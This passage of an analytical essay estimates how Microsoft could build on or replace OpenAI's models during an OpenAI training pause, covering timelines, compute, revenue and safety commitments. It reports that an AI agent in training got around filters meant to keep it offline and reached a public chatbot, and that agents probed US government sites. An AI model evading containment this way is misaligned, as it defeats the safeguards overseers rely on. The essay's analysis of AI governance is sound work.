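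An engineer who copied the correction from a paper might easily miss that detail. OpenAI's code would include it, so the code is a much better guide than a paper, but it might not have a comment explaining why the detail matters. An engineer adapting the code to Microsoft's chips might then change it and discover the mistake only after an expensive run.

Hiring people is the surest way to get such knowledge. The researchers from Ai2 brought experience building whole models, though The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI* reports that the three most prominent kept their university positions. They arrived too late to influence the pre-training of MAI-Base-1 much. They could have contributed more to MAI-Base-2, but Microsoft has not said who did what.

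Missing knowledge would probably slow Microsoft down rather than stop it. Microsoft released its first reasoning model eight months after the October 2025 agreement, and most of what it needed was public or could be rediscovered. The delay could be longer for OpenAI's newest methods, because fewer people outside OpenAI have had time to work them out.

### Using OpenAI's models to do the research

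OpenAI's strongest models could do some of the work that Microsoft lacks people for. AI agents already write a lot of software. Nadella said in July 2026 that one in three pull requests on GitHub involved an agent.

Microsoft AI has also used agents to produce its training material. For MAI-Thinking-1, an agent rebuilt the programs behind 4.87 million candidate repairs. Even at ten minutes each, this would have taken engineers about 400 working years. A better agent could presumably build harder tasks, which Microsoft would need to continue OpenAI's reinforcement learning.

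The effect on the whole of research is smaller than the effect on any one job. If AI can do a share f of the work in a research project and does it k times as fast, the project speeds up by

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / k)

If programming takes up 40 percent of a project and AI makes the programming five times as fast, the whole project goes about 1.5 times as fast. Even instant programming would raise the speed-up only to about 1.7, because the researchers would still have to wait for training runs and decide what to try next. AI could increase the speed-up further by choosing better experiments, so that fewer runs fail.

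The 2026 evidence is mixed on how much OpenAI's models could help Microsoft develop better ones. GPT-6 Astra's results on very hard mathematics suggest that such models can contribute ideas as well as code. But Mercor's tests suggest that leading models are less reliable when building a complete product from scratch, and building a new training system is closer to that than to making a small repair. Neither test measures how much faster a laboratory like Microsoft's would produce a better model with this help.

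Microsoft's licence would give it some advantage over an ordinary customer. It could run as many copies of OpenAI's last model as it had chips for, and fine-tune them on its own research code. It might also have rights to a stronger model that OpenAI kept internal. But Anthropic and Google can use their own best models for research, and those would keep improving after OpenAI's had stopped. Microsoft could also buy access to Claude, but it would then depend on another competitor.

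If Microsoft had OpenAI's code repository, an agent could also make up for some of the missing staff. It could trace why a setting had changed, compare the code with the logs of old runs, and suggest which experiments to repeat. This would work best where OpenAI had kept good records. If only a researcher knew the reason for a change, Microsoft would have to hire that researcher or rerun the experiment.

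## What Microsoft could and would do if OpenAI paused

OpenAI stopped work on its strongest models at least twice in 2026. The second pause lasted 11 days, and Microsoft apparently kept training its own new base model throughout. Such a short pause changes little. In a year-long pause Microsoft could catch up with OpenAI, but other laboratories would probably overtake OpenAI first.

### Who can halt OpenAI's work

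So far, OpenAI's management has made these decisions. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the first halt came in July, after the disclosure of a cyberattack on the start-up Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI slowed the development of Astra because it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, required this. OpenAI's statement *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face incident and the Astra findings as reasons for strengthening its safeguards. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources to safety. OpenAI had launched Astra by 11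 September.

The September pause followed a smaller incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got around the filters meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring software raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to the Beijing newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its newest models and abandoned that training run. It resumed on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* mentions only reinforcement learning and internal use as resuming, so OpenAI may never have stopped pre-training.

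The OpenAI Foundation could also stop OpenAI from releasing a model. In October 2025, OpenAI gave undertakings to the attorneys general of Delaware and California so that they would not oppose its restructuring. These undertakings let the Foundation's safety and security committee oversee how OpenAI develops and releases models. The committee can require precautions, including a halt to a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security questions, the directors of OpenAI Group must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, so Microsoft could not expect them to reject a safety pause to protect its investment.

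The undertakings are explicit about releases but less clear about training, so the committee could more easily keep a finished model off the market than stop OpenAI from building it. If the Foundation wanted to stop training and OpenAI's directors refused, the Foundation could replace them.

### The proposal for a common limit

A company that pauses alone may lose ground to its competitors. Altman and Brockman wrote on 30 November 2026 that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", as The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports. They proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and raise those limits as confidence in safety grows. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They did not explain how anyone would enforce the limits or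 mention a role for governments, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车* (2026).

Pachocki had already suggested log-perplexity as the measure eight days earlier, in an essay covered by Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Under his proposal, laboratories across the industry would not cross a first limit until their monitoring of AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI's models began to produce important mathematical results at a log-perplexity of about 0.76, and the company expects further transformative abilities between about 0.70 and 0.68.

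Suleyman replied the same day that Microsoft would "fully support OpenAI's transparency initiative". He promised to report Microsoft's pre-training progress on a shared set of test texts, and gave scores of 0.819 for MAI-Base-2 and 0.878 for MAI-Base-1. He also suggested that labs with different tokenizers might need to report errors per byte of text. Faisal calls Microsoft the first volunteer for the idea of shared limits, but in the statement he quotes, Suleyman agreed only to share measurements and announced no score at which Microsoft would stop.

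### OpenAI stops training but keeps selling

The September pause was a short example of this. ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for outside developers kept running. Faisal reports that Microsoft's pre-training run ended on 15 October after 38 days. If so, it began around 7 September and continued through the whole pause. This doesn't show that Microsoft was exploiting the pause, since the run had started earlier and OpenAI was fixing a problem with agents that use tools, which aren't involved in pre-training.

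In a longer pause of this kind, Microsoft could keep running and fine-tuning OpenAI's last model while it built better MAI models. The calculation below estimates how long Microsoft would need to match OpenAI without using OpenAI's models. It assumes that OpenAI stops all training on 1 January 2027 and that its best base model then scores 0.76. The total time is

T = P + C / (n · s) + R

P is the time Microsoft needs to prepare the run. C is the amount of computation in FLOP, n is the number of chips and s is the useful speed of each chip. R is the time for post-training.

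The amount of computation depends on the gap between the two base models. On the invented scaling curve used earlier (α of 0.1, irreducible error of 0.5), a run that reaches 0.76 takes (0.319 / 0.26)¹⁰, or about 7.7, times as much computation as MAI-Base-2 if the methods stay the same. But Microsoft's methods would probably improve. On the same curve, the step from MAI-Base-1 to MAI-Base-2 was equivalent to using about 5.5 times as much computation, although the run was only 3.7 times as large. Better methods would account for the remaining factor of about 1.5. If Microsoft's methods improved by the same factor again, it would need 7.7 / 1.5, or about 5.2, times the computation of MAI-Base-2, which is about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

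If Microsoft uses 32,000 GB200 chips, twice as many as before, and each again performs 460 trillion useful operations per second, the run would take about 97 days, or 3.2 months. This estimate adds two months for preparation, since Microsoft is already working on MAI-Base-3, and six months for post-training. MAI-Thinking-1 seems to have needed only about two months of post-training, but it was not a leading agent. Microsoft would match OpenAI after about 11 months, in early December 2027.

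The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Main case | Range | Total time in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 2 months | 0 to 4 months | 9.2 to 13.2 |
| OpenAI's best base model at the start | 0.76 | 0.79 to 0.74 | 9.1 to 15.1 |
| Saving from better methods | 1.5 times | 3 times to none | 9.6 to 12.8 |
| Chips in the run | 32,000 | 64,000 to 16,000 | 9.6 to 14.4 |
| Post-training | 6 months | 2 to 12 months | 7.2 to 17.2 |

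The answer depends most on post-training time, which is also the number with the least evidence behind it. Microsoft could practise post-training on MAI-Base-2 while the new base model was being trained, which might save several months. It might also find that it lacked good enough tasks and graders.

The starting gap could matter more if OpenAI has a much stronger base model that it hasn't announced. If that model scored 0.73, the pre-training run alone would take 11 months on 32,000 chips. Microsoft could get the run back to about 100 days by using roughly 110,000 chips. Adding chips would not shorten post-training as easily, because researchers have to see the results of one experiment before they design the next.

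If Microsoft kept training OpenAI's last model with reinforcement learning, it might within a few months have a model that is better than the one OpenAI sells for at least some tasks.

Anthropic and Google would have the same 11 months, and they need less time to catch up. Anthropic was already ahead of OpenAI in some programming tests in June 2026. *An Eye on OpenAI* (Rolfes, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2 percent on SWE-Bench Pro, against 58.6 percent for GPT-5.5. Anthropic or Google would therefore most likely take the lead, and progress would slow somewhat because one of the leading developers had stopped contributing.

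Other laboratories might slow down too. Anthropic has delayed the pre-training of its next frontier model by six weeks, according to 凤凰网, and says that no safety incident prompted the delay. Six weeks would not give Microsoft time to take the lead.

### OpenAI trains but withholds its best model

OpenAI could also keep training a model but not release it, which the Foundation's committee could require. Microsoft would still have OpenAI's earlier models. It might also be able to use the unreleased one, but the terms for models that OpenAI keeps internal are unclear.

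Microsoft would find it much harder to catch up in this case, because OpenAI would keep moving. Let G be the time Microsoft needs if OpenAI stands still, and r OpenAI's speed of progress divided by Microsoft's. The time to catch up is then

T = G / (1 − r)

If G is 11 months, Microsoft needs 22 months to catch up when OpenAI works half as fast as Microsoft, and 55 months when OpenAI works four-fifths as fast. If OpenAI works at least as fast as Microsoft, Microsoft never catches up. OpenAI might well work that fast, because it could use the withheld model in its own research.

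OpenAI would keep advancing the frontier internally. Once another company, probably Anthropic or Google, passed OpenAI's last release, that company would sell the best available model. Microsoft would gain customers only if its own models were good enough to win them.

This case could also cause the worst dispute between the two companies. Microsoft may be the only outside company with a claim to a model that OpenAI considers too dangerous to release. If OpenAI had to hand over the weights and Microsoft sold access to the model, OpenAI's decision not to release it would achieve little. If the model counted as AGI, OpenAI could try to withhold the weights by citing the licence's undefined safety guardrails.

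### Laboratories agree on a common limit

Under a limit on log-perplexity, Microsoft could keep using OpenAI's existing models and build its own up to the same limit. MAI-Base-2 scores 0.819. On the curve used for the timeline, reaching 0.70 with the same methods would take about 107 times as much computation, or nearly three more steps as large as the one from MAI-Base-1 to MAI-Base-2. A limit of 0.70 would therefore stop OpenAI well before it stopped Microsoft, and Microsoft could use the time in between to catch up.

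Frontier pre-training would then slow and eventually stop at the limit, but post-training could continue. In his reply to OpenAI, Kaplan argued that laboratories would respond to a cap on pre-training by expanding reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". A cap would also shift competition to post-training, where Microsoft has shown the least.

The agreement would need a way to check the scores, and The Rupture Brief notes that neither of OpenAI's essays provides for outside checks. OpenAI and Microsoft can already compare scores on OpenAI's test, but Anthropic and Google would need a new one.

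Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed giving independent evaluators offices, badges and company laptops so that they can watch a laboratory's work from the inside. Huamani's *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to this, although some other technology leaders resent the suggestion that companies cannot ensure safety on their own. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Backs AI Evaluators Amid ‘Slowdown’ Debate* (2026) reports that Nadella supports the idea. Suleyman told Fortune that it was time for the leading laboratories to coordinate on safety, and that this would mean telling third parties how capable their models are, according to Herrera's *Microsoft AI chief* (2026). Both positions would help with checking whether laboratories kept to a limit, but neither Nadella nor Suleyman has accepted a limit.

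Several companies have already signed a broader safety accord at the White House. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* names Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia as participants, but not Microsoft. They agreed to internal controls, independent audits and board oversight. The accord is not legally binding, according to Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, though the White House is considering giving it legal force. Altman hopes that companies will discuss perplexity limits as part of the accord, according to thezvi. If Microsoft is not a party, OpenAI could accept a limit without Microsoft having agreed to anything.

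### A law or order binds all US developers

If the US government restricted training by every American developer, Microsoft would have to stop too. It could probably keep serving OpenAI's models, unless the rules also covered products already on sale, and it could train models below the government's limit. The American frontier would stop advancing, and if the restriction lasted long enough, developers in other countries, most likely China, would take the lead unless their governments imposed a similar limit.

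The details of a pause would matter a great deal to Microsoft. If the government banned training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, Microsoft could still train a model with four times the computation of MAI-Base-2. OpenAI could not use much more computation than it did for GPT-5.6 Sol, if Suleyman's claim about OpenAI's computation is right.

An order could also name particular companies. The National Security Agency has asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, according to Ghosts in the Machine's *OpenAI Stalls at $50BN, a Fifth Below Its Own Target* (2026). A similar request to stop training would leave Microsoft free to continue unless the agency asked it too.

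A general restriction looks unlikely under the current administration. President Trump agreed with President Xi Jinping in September to share information about the dangers of AI, but then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", Condon reports. He said the country was far ahead of China and would stay there.

### Microsoft's money

Microsoft would not clearly gain financially from racing to replace OpenAI. Its stake of about 25 percent in OpenAI was worth roughly $213 billion at the $852 billion valuation that Rolfes gives for June 2026. A long pause would probably reduce that value, and a strong MAI model that took OpenAI's customers could reduce it further.

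OpenAI also pays Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap that the companies have not announced, according to Quartz. Rolfes puts the cap at $38 billion and expects OpenAI to reach it around 2028. Ghosts in the Machine reports that OpenAI's revenue was running at $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026 and had not grown since September. If revenue stayed at that level from 2027 through 2030, Microsoft's 20 percent would come to $40 billion, slightly more than the cap. A pause would then mostly delay the payments, as long as customers stayed with OpenAI.

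This calculation may be too favourable to Microsoft. Rolfes estimates that the effective rate in early 2026 was only about 5 percent, which would bring in $10 billion over the same four years. In that case Microsoft would depend on OpenAI's growth for most of the money, and a pause that stopped the growth would be expensive for it.

OpenAI's $250 billion commitment to spend on Azure is probably the Microsoft interest most at risk. Rolfes projected that OpenAI's commitments to all its computing suppliers would rise from $15 billion in 2026 to $80 billion in 2028, when its revenue would be about $62 billion. If a pause held 2028 revenue at $50 billion, OpenAI would owe its suppliers $30 billion more than it earned, before paying any employees. Microsoft could hold OpenAI to the contract, but it might have to accept lower or later payments.

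Microsoft therefore has good reason to want OpenAI to resume, and to keep building MAI models in case OpenAI does not. If a customer moves a dollar of spending from OpenAI to an MAI model, Microsoft loses up to 20 cents of revenue share and whatever OpenAI would have paid Azure to serve that customer, but it receives the whole dollar and can reuse the chips. Microsoft would rather have that customer itself than lose it to Google.

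Microsoft could protect most of its income during a pause without building the world's most capable model. It could sell OpenAI's existing models, Anthropic's newer ones and its own cheaper ones. Trying to build the most capable model itself would cost far more and might upset the partner it depends on. That would make more financial sense if the pause looked permanent, because Microsoft would then need a replacement for OpenAI's models before customers left.

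### What Microsoft has said it would not build

Microsoft's leaders have also said they would stop under some conditions. In December 2025, Suleyman told Bloomberg that Microsoft would not continue to develop a system that might escape human control. Nadella wrote in September 2026 that AI was not worth pursuing unless it helped people and stayed under their control. According to *微软开始强调“人类控制权* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, he also supported "deliberate pacing", meaning that developers should slow down where safety work needs time.

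Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, published in February 2025, covers AI that could help people make weapons of mass destruction or carry out serious cyberattacks, and AI that could do advanced work autonomously. Microsoft says that if it finds a risk it cannot reduce enough, it will pause development and deployment until it can.

The day after Nadella's post, Microsoft AI published a 37-page draft code of conduct for its MAI models and opened it to public comment (*Humanist AI in practice*, 2026). Bishop (2026) reports in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* that the draft bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. The draft also bars them from expanding their own goals. According to 虎嗅网, Microsoft says in the draft that it would accept less general and less autonomous models to avoid a superintelligence that could get around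 safety constraints.

These commitments cover Microsoft's own systems, and none requires Microsoft to stop because OpenAI has stopped. If OpenAI paused after finding a danger in its own model, Microsoft could reasonably conclude that MAI models, which are weaker and trained differently, did not yet have the same problem. The code would not slow Microsoft much in any case, because it mostly governs how a model behaves and sets no limit on computation.

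These public promises are also not binding in the way a contract is. Microsoft can revise the framework, and the code is still a draft. The interviews and posts have no legal force of their own, although breaking the promises could damage Microsoft's reputation with the banks and hospitals that buy its products. The terms that bind Microsoft are in its agreement with OpenAI and include the compute thresholds. The revenue share and the Azure commitment are also binding, but they require OpenAI to pay and do not restrict what Microsoft trains.

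Microsoft's safety framework could become legally binding. A 2025 California law requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks once they have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. MAI-Base-2 took about a quarter of that. The MAI-Base-3 run in the timeline would exceed it, so the law would start to apply around when Microsoft caught up with OpenAI's base models. Even then, Microsoft could change the framework if it published the change and its reasons.

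### Whether Microsoft would make a pause pointless

A critic could use Microsoft's position to make a strong case against OpenAI pausing alone. When the pause began, Microsoft would already have OpenAI's last released model on its own computers, with the right to train it further. It would also have a base model about one generation behind, a great many chips and no binding promise to stop. Microsoft, which released MAI-Thinking-1 without structured tests for dangerous capabilities, would continue working towards more capable AI with some of the same technology. OpenAI would meanwhile lose revenue and researchers, and with them some of its influence over how others develop AI.

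The best reply to this case is that OpenAI's main competitors are Anthropic and Google, not Microsoft. They would probably pass OpenAI's last model before Microsoft did, so the frontier would advance at nearly the same pace if Microsoft did nothing. If a pause by OpenAI alone is futile, they are the main reason. A pause can also be useful without stopping the whole field. In September, OpenAI needed 11 days to fix a gap in its own controls, and Microsoft's work would not have made that repair any less valuable.

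The reply is convincing for a pause of a few weeks or months, which is too short for Microsoft to build a successor. It is weaker for a pause of more than a year, since Microsoft would then become another strong competitor. It also does not fully answer the worry about OpenAI's last model, because Microsoft, unlike Anthropic and Google, has the weights and could start training the model further immediately. If OpenAI paused because that model was already dangerous, the main safeguards would be the compute thresholds and any safety conditions in the unpublished contract.
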